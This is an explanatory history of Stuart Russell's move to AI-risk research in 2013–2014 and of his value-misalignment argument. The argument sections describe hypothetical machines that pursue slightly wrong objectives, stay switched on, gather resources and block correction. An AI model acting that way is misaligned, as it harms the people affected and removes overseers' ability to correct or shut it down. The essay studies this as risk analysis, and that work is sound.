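# Stuart Russell's turn to AI risk: provably beneficial AI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI

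## Russell and the rational-agent view of AI before 2013

Stuart Russell (born 1962) is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author with Peter Norvig of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook on AI. From 2013 he argued in public that his field, if it succeeded on its own terms, might produce machines that people could not control. He came to trace the danger to the definition of AI he had taught for years, under which a machine is intelligent to the extent that it chooses actions likely to achieve its objectives. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley to work on machines that would instead serve people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. Both the criticism and the alternative rely on concepts Russell had used since the 1980s.

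### From physics to Berkeley

In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) describes his younger self as a techno-optimist. He wrote a chess program at school in 1975, had seen *2001* and a lot of *Star Trek*, and gave little thought to machines getting out of control. He took a first in physics at Oxford in 1982, but a conversation there with the theorist Chris Llewellyn Smith, later director of CERN, helped to put him off the subject. Llewellyn Smith was translating the 81 grand unified theories then existing into mathematical logic to find out which were the same. He had translated 64 and found only three distinct theories. Two were untestable in principle, and the third would have needed about 10^31 years to show any observable effect.

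Russell went to Stanford for a doctorate in computer science instead. His first adviser, Doug Lenat, hoped that his Eurisko program would grow into an arbitrarily intelligent system. His second, Michael Genesereth, shared the ambition but wanted theorems in every paper. Russell finished in 1986 with a thesis on how a learning system can use what it already knows, and then joined the Berkeley faculty. In 1995 he won the Computers and Thought Award, the leading international prize for AI researchers under 35. He then became a fellow of the main AI and computing societies, and received a national teaching award in 2005 and the Blaise Pascal Chair in Paris in 2012.

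Most of his colleagues, and nearly all their students, knew him through the textbook, which came out in 1995, with new editions in 2003 and 2009. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) put its use at 1,200 universities and ranked it 22nd among the most-cited publications in computer science. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that had been warning about advanced AI for years and was glad of the company.)

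### The rational agent

Russell and Norvig organize the textbook around the *rational agent*. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program, a robot taxi or a person. A rational agent chooses the actions expected to best achieve its objective, given what it has perceived. Russell and Norvig open the second chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, by calling rational agents central to their approach, and they plan to use the concept to develop a small set of principles for building successful systems. They treat search, logic, planning, vision and learning as ways to help an agent choose better actions.

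Under an older definition, which came from logic, a rational agent has a goal and takes any action that it believes is guaranteed to reach it. Russell objected that there are no guarantees in the real world, which is full of trade-offs. For example, people don't want to reach a destination if they would die on the way. Economists already had a definition that allowed for both uncertainty and trade-offs. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The *expected utility* of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. The rational action is the one with the highest expected utility.

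A robot taxi taking a passenger to a train can choose between two routes. The motorway has a 0.8 probability of getting them there comfortably, which has a utility of 100. Otherwise they miss the train, which has a utility of 0. The back roads are certain to get them there, but with a scramble at the end, which has a utility of 70. The motorway's expected utility is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, so the taxi takes the motorway. If missing the train has a utility of −100 instead, the motorway's expected utility falls to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) = 60, and the taxi takes the back roads. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the choice depends on the utility a person assigned to missing the train.

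In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian write that the utility function is external to the agent and its environment, and that it defines the problem the designer has to solve. Only some agents contain an explicit copy of it. The paper doesn't discuss where the function comes from or what happens if it is wrong, an omission that was normal at the time.

In problems that run over many steps, the utility function usually takes the form of a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state or action, and the agent maximizes the sum. If a warehouse robot earns 10 for delivering a parcel and loses 1 for each second on the way, a four-second route is worth 6 and a seven-second route is worth 3. In *reinforcement learning*, the robot starts without knowing which actions earn rewards. It tries some, records the rewards that follow, and shifts towards the actions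 that have led to larger totals. The designer still has to write the reward function. In 1998 Russell posed the reverse problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behavior, known as *inverse reinforcement learning*.

### Bounded optimality

Russell doubted the standard definition of rationality on computational grounds long before he questioned its safety. While an agent works out the best action, the world changes. He points out that we cannot maximize utility even in chess, where the board is tiny and fully visible. A program that computes the perfect move might take 10^50 times too long. If the goal of AI is to build agents that maximize utility, that goal is impossible to achieve.

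One response is to have the machine reason about what is worth thinking about. Russell worked on this too, and used it to steer the search in game-playing programs. But reasoning about reasoning also takes time, and choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than the original problem. His way out was to stop asking which *action* is rational and to ask which *program* is best. A real machine has finite speed and finite memory, so only finitely many programs can run on it, and at least one of them must do at least as well as all the rest. Russell and Subramanian write the two standards side by side. V stands for the expected utility that an agent earns across a set of environments **E**:

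- Perfect rationality: choose the function f, out of all possible mappings from perceptions to actions, that maximizes V(f, **E**).
- Bounded optimality: choose the program l, out of those that can run on machine M, that maximizes V(l, M, **E**).

They illustrate the second standard with three decision procedures. The first takes 2 seconds and produces an action of quality 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds for 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment within ten seconds, and the machine then acts on the best answer it has finished. The 7-second procedure beats the deadline only three times in ten, so running it alone has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure finishes half the time, for an expected value of 0.25. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one also gives 0.25, and no sequence does better. On a machine twice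 as fast, the 7-second procedure alone is better than the 5-second one, at about 0.46 to 0.38. The right program therefore depends on the speed of the hardware and on when the machine has to act, and the classical definition leaves out both.

Such exact results are hard to get for anything complicated. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a looser standard, under which a program is acceptable if it would match every rival when run on a machine faster by some constant factor. They tested one program of this kind on a simulated mail sorter, which has to read each address before the next letter arrives. On a machine four times as fast, the program sorted more letters, and more accurately, than programs tailored to each arrival rate.

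Russell and Subramanian trace the phrase "bounded optimality" to Eric Horvitz in 1987, and they discuss precursors in the work of the economist Herbert Simon and the statistician I. J. Good. Russell made the idea precise and made large claims for it. Furcy (1999) reports that Russell and Eric Wefald, in a 1991 book, proposed to redefine AI as the design of boundedly optimal agents. By 1995 Russell was more guarded, saying that AI could "usefully" be characterized this way and that the proposal might or might not stand the test of time. Psychologists have since used the idea too. In *Humans*, Griffiths connects it with his account of how people reason with limited mental resources.

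Russell had already tried once to redefine the goal of AI research, but he had changed only part of it. Bounded optimality narrows the set of programs from which the designer chooses, but the utility function is still outside the machine and assumed to be correct. The 1995 paper also sets out a method in which researchers define a property P, build systems that provably have P, and make sure that P is something "we actually care about". In his work on beneficial AI, Russell kept the demand for proof but chose a different P.

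### Long-term risk in the textbook

Russell and Norvig ended the 1995 edition with a short discussion headed "What if we do succeed?". Russell's slides for a 2015 talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, show what appear to be two passages from it. One borrows a joke from David Lodge's novel *Small World*, whose hero dismays a panel of literary theorists by asking what would follow if they were right. It adds that AI researchers can be just as confused when asked what happens if they succeed. The other notes that futurists such as Hans Moravec thought humanity's survival might matter less once it had created higher intelligences, and ends with "Something to think about, anyway."

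By his own account, Russell saw a fairly balanced picture in 1994, with enormous possible benefits set against mass unemployment and a problem of control. He could see that gorillas had fared badly after a more intelligent species arrived. But he did not yet understand well why people would lose control of machines they had designed themselves, and without that explanation the gorilla analogy proves little.

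The subject then became a regular part of the book. *Chapter 26.3*, a set of course notes from Montana State University in 2005, when the second edition was current, lists six questions about the ethics of developing AI. The first five concern jobs, leisure, uniqueness, privacy and accountability, and the last is "Will the human race end?"

In the third edition the equivalent passage ran to three and a half pages, while the other risks got a paragraph or two each. Russell and Norvig distinguish three ways in which an AI system might do great harm. It might misjudge the state of the world, like a missile-defense system that detects an attack where there is none. It might have the wrong utility function. For example, the best course for a machine told to minimize human suffering would be to kill everyone, since people will find a way to suffer even in paradise. Or its learning might turn it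 into something nobody intended. They call this third risk the most serious, and in discussing it they introduce Good's 1965 argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at designing machines builds a still better one, and so on until human intelligence is far behind.

Russell and Norvig then turn to people outside the academic mainstream, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who had called for "Friendly AI", meaning AI designed from the start not to want to harm humans. They add that a fixed utility function would not achieve this, because moral views change. A powerful machine built in 1800 with the morals of the day would now be fighting to bring back slavery. They cite Steve Omohundro for the hypothesis that even a chess program could endanger society, and Marvin Minsky for the suggestion that a program built to settle the Riemann hypothesis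 might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. They conclude only that a program that can learn and alter itself needs safeguards, even if its owner just wants it to play chess.

Readers who already worried about AI were delighted. In the comments under *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* (2011), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader called the textbook's discussion the biggest boost in legitimacy for Friendly AI that they could think of. Another complained that Russell and Norvig had misread Yudkowsky, or had quietly disagreed with him, by describing the task as one of "checks and balances". In these pages Russell and Norvig mostly surveyed other people's views, and they discussed the problem in their own voice only in the fourth edition. Still, most of the later argument is already there. The example about suffering is a clear case of a machine doing harm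 by achieving exactly the objective that people gave it. But in 2009 it was the second item on a list, and the rest of the book explained how to maximize a utility function that somebody else had supplied.

### What other researchers thought

Russell had tried to interest his colleagues in the question, with little success. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture". He came away with the impression that most people in the field did not want to focus on the long-term effects of major advances, according to *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), notes by GiveWell, a charity evaluator that was looking into AI risk. He was recalling the workshop some fifteen years later, but what the field did next collectively fits his impression fairly well.

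In 2008 Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on long-term AI futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, many of them among the best known in the field, but Russell is not among them. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. The chairs were careful to limit the comparison, since the biologists had faced fast and alarming developments, whereas AI researchers openly found the pace of their field somewhat disappointing.

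Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, report that the panelists were skeptical overall about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. One group of panelists suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and turning attention to shorter-term problems. But the panelists also agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study it properly. In 2014, Russell told GiveWell that the panel's main conclusion was that the technology was too far off to matter yet, which reflects the panel's overall skepticism but omits its call for research.

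Selman later remembered the mood in much the same way in *Intelligence Explosion*. The panel had felt no great urgency, and the warnings had come from outside AI and seemed alarmist. Five years later, he saw a change of sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers, which he attributed mainly to machine perception finally starting to work. Russell organized a panel at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2013, and in his own slides, *The Future of AI*, he returned to the textbook's question, "What if We Succeed?"

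## How Russell became convinced, 2013 to 2014

In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers, Russell writes that by 2013 he had become convinced that the danger of superhuman AI belonged in the mainstream of his field, and that it was possibly the most important question facing humanity. He doesn't say what convinced him. He also described most of what happened next years later, in the book and in interviews. Some records from the time survive, including his slides, a radio broadcast and a charity's notes of a conversation with him, but they don't always match his memories.

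### Beijing and Dulwich

The earliest of these records is from a panel Russell chaired at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Beijing on 9 August 2013. He opened his slides with the field's belief, "The more intelligent, the better". As reasons to expect success, he cited accelerating progress, an industrial and military race already under way, and the possibility that researchers would soon have a roadmap. He said success would be the biggest event in human history, and perhaps the last. He then asked what the best and worst plausible cases for AI were, whether researchers could affect the outcome, whether the solutions were technical or social, and what the field should do now, leaving the answers to the discussion. The Future of Humanity Institute (2013), an Oxford research group with a member on the panel, had similarly announced the event as a discussion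 of risks, benefits and what the field could do to prevent problems.

The panel was held on a Friday afternoon, after the last of the contributed talks, but the hall was full, according to Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath, one of the speakers. Her blog post from the same month, *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013), describes an intense but cordial argument about whether humanity ever really faces existential threats. One panelist objected that past disasters had destroyed only particular groups, and Bryson replied that groups were getting bigger. When an audience member asked what the panel recommended, Russell, as far as she could remember, wanted AI researchers to get their act together as the people working on biological weapons had under Nixon, and to do better than the physicists had. He also resisted her calling the topic AI ethics.

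In November 2013 Russell gave a talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery, an art museum in south London, to an audience made up mostly of retired people with no scientific training. According to the account he published six years later in *Human Compatible*, he nominated five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity: we all die, for example in an asteroid impact or a pandemic; we all live forever, because medicine has solved aging; we invent faster-than-light travel and conquer the universe; a superior alien civilization visits us; or we invent *superintelligent AI*, meaning AI that makes better decisions than humans across nearly all domains.

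Russell picked superintelligent AI because it would help people avoid physical catastrophes and achieve eternal life and faster-than-light travel, if those are possible. He compared its arrival to that of aliens, which it would resemble in many ways, though it was much more likely and people had some say over it. He asked the audience to imagine a message from a superior civilization saying it would reach Earth in thirty to fifty years. The result would be pandemonium, he said, yet humanity had barely responded to the expected arrival of AI. In a later talk he turned this into a joke in which the aliens send an email and the United Nations sends an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. His 2015 slides include the exchange.

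The comparison with aliens is a good answer to people who think a danger several decades away can wait. If aliens were coming and preparation took decades, it would be foolish to wait until they were in orbit. But the aliens are threatening because they have purposes of their own, while a machine has whatever purposes people build into it. Russell still had to explain how those purposes could go wrong, which was the step he had been missing in 1994.

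Three months before his Dulwich talk, Russell showed a full hall in Beijing the sentence about the biggest event in human history. He remembers Dulwich as the place where he first tried out his ideas in public, and he attributes the sentence to that talk, which may well have been the first time he presented it to people who were not AI researchers. The slip is minor, and the slides otherwise support his dating, since by August 2013 he thought the question important enough to put to his whole profession. It is harder to tell how likely he thought a bad outcome was, because he wrote "perhaps".

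### The Paris Metro

Russell was then on sabbatical in Paris, where he had joined a choir. *AI and Uncertainty*, an article based partly on a fall 2022 interview with him, describes a winter evening in 2014 when he was taking the Metro to a rehearsal. He was listening to the piece he was about to practice, Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, a choral arrangement of the *Adagio for Strings*. The music moved him, and it occurred to him that the purpose of AI was to improve the overall quality of human experience.

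He had told the story before, to Harry de Quetteville of the *Daily Telegraph*. In de Quetteville's *Will AI rule the world?*, Russell's next thought was that AI doesn't know what the quality of human experience is. This struck him as an interesting new way of thinking about the subject, so he "tucked it away".

The thought probably appealed to him because the textbook's rational agent needs an objective from its designer, and no designer can write down the quality of human experience. So the machine has to start with incomplete information about the purpose it serves and learn more from people as it goes along. Russell later based his research programme on this idea.

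The 2022 interview contains more of the programme than the *Telegraph* version. In the *Telegraph*, the machine is simply ignorant, and Russell sets the idea aside for later. In the interview, he said a key part of the epiphany was realizing that the machine's uncertainty about human objectives is permanent, which is a much more developed claim. He had spent years working on such machines by then, so his later conclusions could naturally have influenced his memory. The date is also slightly imprecise. De Quetteville writes "nearly 10 years ago", which could mean before 2014, and a winter evening in 2014 could have been before or after Russell's conversation with GiveWell at the end of February.

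### The conversation with GiveWell

On 28 February 2014 Russell spoke to Alexander Berger, an analyst at GiveWell, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student at Stanford. GiveWell's published notes of his main points are the fullest early record of his thinking. He told them that the case for putting off work on AI risk was weaker than it had been five or ten years before. Progress had sped up in many areas of AI and in the design of autonomous systems. A company or even an individual researcher could also make billions of dollars from a marginal improvement in an algorithm. Once the technology existed, he expected a race to improve and deploy it, much as with nuclear weapons, and he thought that regulators might struggle to keep up, which would make it important to work on safety before the race was fully under way.

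Russell expected the effects of powerful AI to be large and probably positive on balance, but with very high variance. Similarly, a bet that wins 100 or loses 60 on a coin toss has a positive expected value of 20, but anyone holding it still has a strong reason to look for ways to remove the loss.

Russell had several explanations for his colleagues' lack of interest. For years, the people who talked about the risk had been science-fiction writers and a fringe of the AI community, usually without strong technical credentials, so the subject didn't seem serious. Researchers who were deeply invested in AI's benefits sometimes saw the warnings as a technophobic attack on their field. Researchers also had more immediate problems to work on and no international body to give them guidelines. Russell thought the defensive researchers had misjudged their own interests, because society would tolerate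 advanced AI, like nuclear power, only if it seemed safe, and reckless deployment would forfeit the benefits they cared about.

These are mostly reasons someone might ignore a good argument. In this list, Russell gives less weight to the possibility that his colleagues had considered the argument and rejected it, as the AAAI panel largely had in 2009. His best reply to the panelists was that the pace of the field had changed since then.

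Russell already had a specific danger in mind. It was unclear how to write a utility function that a powerful machine could maximize without making unacceptable decisions. Teaching the machine through reinforcement learning doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to define when the machine receives a reward. The designer of a warehouse robot, for example, has to decide what counts as a delivery. That definition is also an objective, and it can be wrong in the same ways. Russell cited the "paperclip argument" of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine told to make paperclips pursues that goal at everyone's expense, and said that it applied to both methods. He saw raising children as the only ready model for getting an intelligent system to behave reasonably among people, and evolution had taken a long time to develop that process, with far from perfect results.

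He also considered whether people could avoid the problem by building a system that wasn't an agent. A superintelligent theorem-prover would only work out whether propositions were valid, so most of its dangers would depend on what people did with its answers. In theory, it could also check whether a superintelligent agent's design was safe before anyone switched the agent on. But the theorem-prover would need a formal statement of what the agent should be like, and experts disagreed about whether anybody could write one.

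He was more hopeful about policing. Building a superintelligent system would take a lot of infrastructure and expertise even after people understood the principles, whereas nearly anyone could splice genes into bacteria in a rudimentary lab. He thought the rules on nuclear technology might be a model for controlling theorem-provers, and that the main question would be who could own or use them.

The key obstacle, in his view, was that researchers had no technical framework in which to study the risk. He suggested bringing about a dozen of them together for a retreat of a week or two. It would then probably take a few years to publish a framework and get some useful results, and only after that would government funders such as DARPA or the National Science Foundation be likely to pay for a full programme. (What he set up in 2016 was a center, with a good deal more money than a retreat needs.)

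GiveWell's notes don't mention machines that are uncertain of their objective. By itself, this is weak evidence that Russell hadn't yet thought of them, because the notes are a summary and he may have had the idea without mentioning it to a charity. Stronger evidence is that he told GiveWell the field lacked a framework and would need years to produce one, which people don't usually say when they think they have found the answer. The notes also don't mention inverse reinforcement learning, his own idea from 1998, though it seems an obvious third option after writing the objective function and training the machine by reward. He would probably have brought it up if he had been looking for a danger to fit a favorite technique.

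The technique and the uncertainty both appear in his 2015 slides. He proposed giving a machine a "broad Bayesian prior for human payoff", so that it would start by treating many accounts of what people want as possible and explore cautiously until it knew more. He also recommended inverse reinforcement learning in a March 2015 interview, recorded in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). A household robot might watch its owner get up, make coffee and become happy, and conclude that people value coffee in the morning. But in the same interview Russell said that "we will have to build in these value functions", and that a machine which had got the basics right should not be able to do much harm. A year after the Metro ride, permanent uncertainty was not yet the center of his account.

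By August 2013, Russell was publicly raising the possibility that AI might be the last event in human history. This was some months before the Metro ride, if the ride took place in 2014, and more than a year before he wrote a proposal that included a machine's uncertainty about human wishes.

### *Transcendence*

*Transcendence*, a film in which Johnny Depp plays an AI researcher whose wife uploads his mind to a computer, opened in the United States in April 2014. Russell was at a conference in Iceland when National Public Radio called to ask for an interview about it. He hadn't seen the film, because it wouldn't open in Paris until June, but he was about to make a detour to Boston for a Defense Department meeting. By his account in *Human Compatible*, he took a taxi from the airport to the nearest theater showing it, sat in the second row, and shrank in his seat as he watched activists who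 feared superintelligent AI gun down an AI professor from Berkeley.

On 19 April the *Huffington Post* published an article by Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The article used the film as a news peg, and Russell calls it a review, but Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, traces the idea to a meeting on 15 March. About thirty people had come to his house near Boston for the first brainstorming session of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he had just helped to found, and Wilczek proposed an op-ed that would make the subject harder to ignore. Tegmark recruited Hawking as well as Russell, whom he had never met. *The New York Times* and many other American newspapers turned the article down, so Tegmark posted it on his own *Huffington Post* blog, and Arianna Huffington put it at the top of the front page.

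The Independent published the article in Britain on 1 May as *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. The four scientists begin with the benefits, such as an end to war, disease and poverty, and call the creation of AI the biggest event in human history and possibly the last. They mention autonomous weapons in the near term and economic upheaval after that. In the longer term, they write, no physical law rules out computation more advanced than the human brain's, and machines able to improve their own design might outsmart financial markets and develop weapons that people couldn't understand. They say the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can. They repeat the comparison with the aliens, this time with humanity replying that it will leave the lights on, and complain that hardly anyone outside four small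 nonprofits is doing serious research on the problem.

The article's argument is less complete than the one Russell had given GiveWell two months before. It explains why a superintelligent machine would be powerful, but not why it would do anything harmful, and it doesn't mention the difficulty of specifying an objective. A skeptical AI researcher could have accepted everything it said about physics and still seen no problem. Russell gave a fuller answer on the radio programme *Science Friday*, in a discussion that Science Friday's *Science Goes To The Movies* (2014) dates to 9 May. He compared machines to the genie in the old stories, who grants wishes literally and never gives people what they really wanted. According to the excerpts in MIRI's *Christof Koch and Stuart Russell on machine superintelligence*, he added that legislators had been trying for 300 years to write tax laws without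 loopholes and had not yet succeeded.

This had nothing to do with machines becoming conscious, although The World titled its 2014 write-up of the same broadcast *Scientists are starting to worry about 'conscious' machines*. Russell said that nobody he knew in AI was seriously trying to build a conscious machine. He said that if someone gave him a trillion dollars to build one, he would give the money back because he would have no idea where to start.

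He also said on air that he had organized a meeting in Paris that Tuesday, and that senior researchers who had never shown any concern in public were telling him privately that they took the issue seriously. The meeting was almost certainly the workshop on the future of AI held on 6 May alongside a conference on autonomous agents. The Future of Humanity Institute's *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (2015) lists a talk from the workshop. Russell doesn't name the senior researchers, so listeners couldn't check how many there were. In *Human Compatible*, he treats the April article as having publicly and irrevocably committed him to the view that his own field posed a potential risk to his own species.

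### Why then?

Faster progress is the cause with the best support in the early records. Russell put it on his slides in Beijing and gave it to GiveWell as a reason to act. In June 2014, when Tegmark first met him in a Paris café, he explained that progress in AI had persuaded him that human-level AI this century was a real possibility. (Tegmark published this three years later, but he was reporting what Russell said to him, and it fits the documents.)

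It is less clear that *deep learning*, the training of many-layered neural networks, impressed him most. *Human Compatible* dates its dramatic advances in speech recognition, vision and translation from about 2011, which would fit a change of mind by 2013. But Russell didn't name it on the Beijing slides, and it isn't in GiveWell's notes. The April article cites self-driving cars, a computer's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and assistants such as Siri. Deep learning becomes prominent only in 2015, when Russell listed it on his slides and told Quanta Magazine about a DeepMind network that had learned within hours to play Atari games better than people, given only the screen and the goal of raising the score. If a newborn baby did that, he said, you would think it was possessed. He may have had deep learning in mind all along, but in 2013 and 2014 he talked about progress across the field.

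Progress in AI explains why Russell thought the problem was urgent, but to fear AI's success he also needed a reason to expect that people would lose control of machines they had designed. The arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom were important in helping to give him one. Omohundro, whom the textbook had cited in 2009, argued that a machine with almost any objective does better if it stays switched on and gains resources, so even a harmless-sounding objective could bring it into conflict with people. In an essay late in 2014, Russell distinguished Omohundro's arguments from the many unconvincing ones that people had already refuted, according to CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014). He told Quanta that the case for concern had become more refined over the last few years, and that the most convincing version involved a machine that is extremely good at optimizing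 a utility function that isn't quite right.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* can't have convinced Russell, since it came out only in the second half of 2014, though he knew Bostrom's paperclip example by February of that year. But his slides from August 2013 quote only I. J. Good, who described the first ultraintelligent machine as the last invention people need ever make, and they contain no argument about objectives. Russell may have left that argument out because the slides were an introduction to a panel, or he may have first become convinced that the question was enormous and then worked out, with help from outside his field, what exactly was wrong.

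The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which studies threats to humanity's survival, probably played a smaller part in convincing Russell. The earliest dated sign of his connection to it comes half a year after Beijing, and a center of this kind tends to invite people who already share its concerns. He was on its advisory board by February 2014, when he told GiveWell that CSER was trying to turn abstract theorizing about risk into real technical inquiry. CSER announced his appointment alongside the philosopher Peter Singer's. The board did give Russell useful colleagues. Hawking and Tegmark were also members, as Moss (2014) noted on the website of Cambridge's philosophy faculty, so three of the four people who wrote the April article were CSER advisers.

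That leaves the question Russell had been asking since before the textbook, which he traces in *Human Compatible* to a coincidence. His parents had sold their house in Birmingham to the novelist David Lodge, so he read some of Lodge's novels after moving to Berkeley, and in *Small World* he found the scene he later borrowed for the textbook. This long interest helps explain why Russell, rather than an equally eminent colleague, took up the subject, but it doesn't explain the timing, because he had been asking the question for about twenty years without concluding that it was the most important one facing humanity.

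Most likely, then, rapid progress made an old question urgent, at a time when people outside the academic mainstream had worked out a better answer to it than the one Russell had in 1994. He changed his mind about how soon successful AI might arrive and how much of his own time it deserved, and by the end of April 2014 he had said so on the front page of the *Huffington Post*. Calling this a conversion is misleading, because he had never taught that successful AI would be harmless, and in February 2014 he still expected it to do more good than harm. He eventually gave up a different belief, that a machine should optimize a fixed objective that people give it. In February 2014 he could explain why that was dangerous, but he had told GiveWell of no alternative.

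## Value misalignment: the risk argument of 2014 and its critics

In November 2014 Russell put his whole argument into a few paragraphs, as a comment on somebody else's essay. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had just published *The Myth Of AI* (2014) on Edge, a website where scientists and writers reply to one another. Lanier thought the fear of superintelligent machines had become a kind of religion, with its own end of days and its own supreme being. Edge lists eighteen people who responded, among them the psychologist Steven Pinker and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Russell called his response "Of Myths and Moonshine". He complained that many of the other contributors were answering the bad arguments for worrying about AI and ignoring the better ones. His own version runs roughly as follows:

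1. The concern is a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions. It doesn't depend on the machine becoming conscious.
2. A high-quality decision is one with high expected utility, and the utility function presumably comes from the designer. It may not match the values of the human race, which are very hard to pin down.
3. A sufficiently capable system will prefer to go on existing and to acquire physical and computing resources, because both help it succeed in its task.
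4. So a highly capable system with a slightly wrong objective can do great harm, and people may be unable to undo it.

Russell thought he only had to show convincingly that the chance of this happening was more than infinitesimal, not prove that it would happen.

The risk argument depends on both the claim about values and the claim about survival, because the danger comes from a machine that has the wrong objective and also has good reasons to stop anyone correcting it. A wrong objective is an ordinary engineering mistake if people can switch the machine off and try again. A machine that gathers resources is welcome if it uses them for what people want.

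### What happens to the things left out

Russell argued that a slightly wrong objective could do great harm. When a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective includes only k of them, he wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* reproduces the passage.

Suppose a machine divides 10 units of resources between output, x, and clean air, y, and its instructions are to maximize x. Each unit it spends on clean air lowers x by one, so it picks x = 10 and y = 0. A person whose welfare is x times y gets 0, whereas an equal split would have given them 25.

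| Output x (the machine's score) | Clean air y | The person's welfare, x × y |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the machine starts at x = 2, the first three units it moves make the person better off, and the fourth makes them worse off by only 1. A weak machine that got stuck at x = 6 would look like a success. A stronger machine with the same objective would continue to x = 10 and ruin them. This is why Russell connects the danger with capability, and why an objective that has worked well so far may not be safe to give to a better optimizer.

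Russell wrote "often", and the claim does fail in some cases. If clean air doesn't compete with output for the same 10 units, maximizing output doesn't require reducing it. If workers fall ill in dirty air, the machine will allocate as many units to clean air as it needs to keep output up. If its instructions are to produce 5 units and stop, its goal neither pushes y down to 0 nor protects it. The harm also depends on the person's preferences. If their welfare is x plus y, every split gives them 10, so the lopsided one does them no harm.

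*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes the remark as a theorem. In its model, a person cares about L features of a world with limited resources, but the machine's reward includes only J of them, where J < L. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimizing any such incomplete objective indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

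Economists have long studied similar problems. If a factory pollutes a river because nobody charges it for the damage, economists call the damage an externality, and Russell has said that externalities are essentially his point. The literature review in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also relates the problem to Goodhart's law, which describes how optimizing a stand-in for a goal can lead away from the goal.

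### Value misalignment and the origin of the term

Value misalignment is a difference between the objective a machine pursues and what people want. On his 2015 slides, Russell described the danger as AI that is incredibly good at achieving something other than what we really want. He put asterisks after "we" and "really", presumably because both words need explaining.

Value misalignment differs from malice because the machine in the example has no ill will toward the person and needs only to be good at making decisions. It also differs from a malfunction, such as a broken sensor that makes the machine misjudge how much it is producing, because the misaligned machine works perfectly. Misuse would involve an owner who wants to poison the neighborhood. Russell treats misuse on the slides as a separate problem, in which the machine's goals match those of a "nefarious subgroup", and he notes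 that synthetic biology and nuclear fission share this problem. Good security and regulation might keep a machine away from a malicious owner, but they wouldn't help a well-meaning owner who had left clean air out of the machine's goals.

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, was writing about the value alignment problem in the 1960s, before it had that name. Yudkowsky called the goal "Friendly AI", and Bostrom wrote of the "control problem". In "Of Myths and Moonshine", Russell proposed building intelligence that is provably aligned with human values, and called the task the value alignment problem. The LessWrong post *Resolved who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traces the now standard term "AI alignment" back to that essay, by way of Rob Bensinger of MIRI and then Yudkowsky.

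Accounts differ on who coined the term "AI alignment". In the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*, one contributor recalls that Russell suggested the word to MIRI in 2014, before anyone had used it in public. MIRI's drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October but had changed to "aligned AI" by 20 November, which fits that recollection. But another contributor asked Russell at an event, and he said he hadn't coined the term. Both may be right, since MIRI dropped "value" so that people wouldn't mistake learning human values for the whole problem. Most likely, Russell suggested "value alignment" and MIRI shortened it.

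### Could good decisions be dangerous?

Lanier argues in his essay that the danger lies in the *actuator*, the part that acts on the physical world, rather than in decision-making. He imagines cheap drones that fly around killing people, and says it makes no difference to the victims whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI program sent them. In his view, talk of AI distracts people from the hard political job of controlling the actuator.

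This is a good argument for controlling drones. But how much harm an actuator can do depends on how well it is used, and a good enough decision-maker can acquire more actuators. Russell pointed out that the internet would connect such a machine to billions of screens and most of our infrastructure. In his slides he added that it wouldn't need an army of robots, since people change the world with words.

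Others doubt that a general ability to make good decisions exists. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell answered in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an extract from his 2019 book, that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than humans but have gained little from them.

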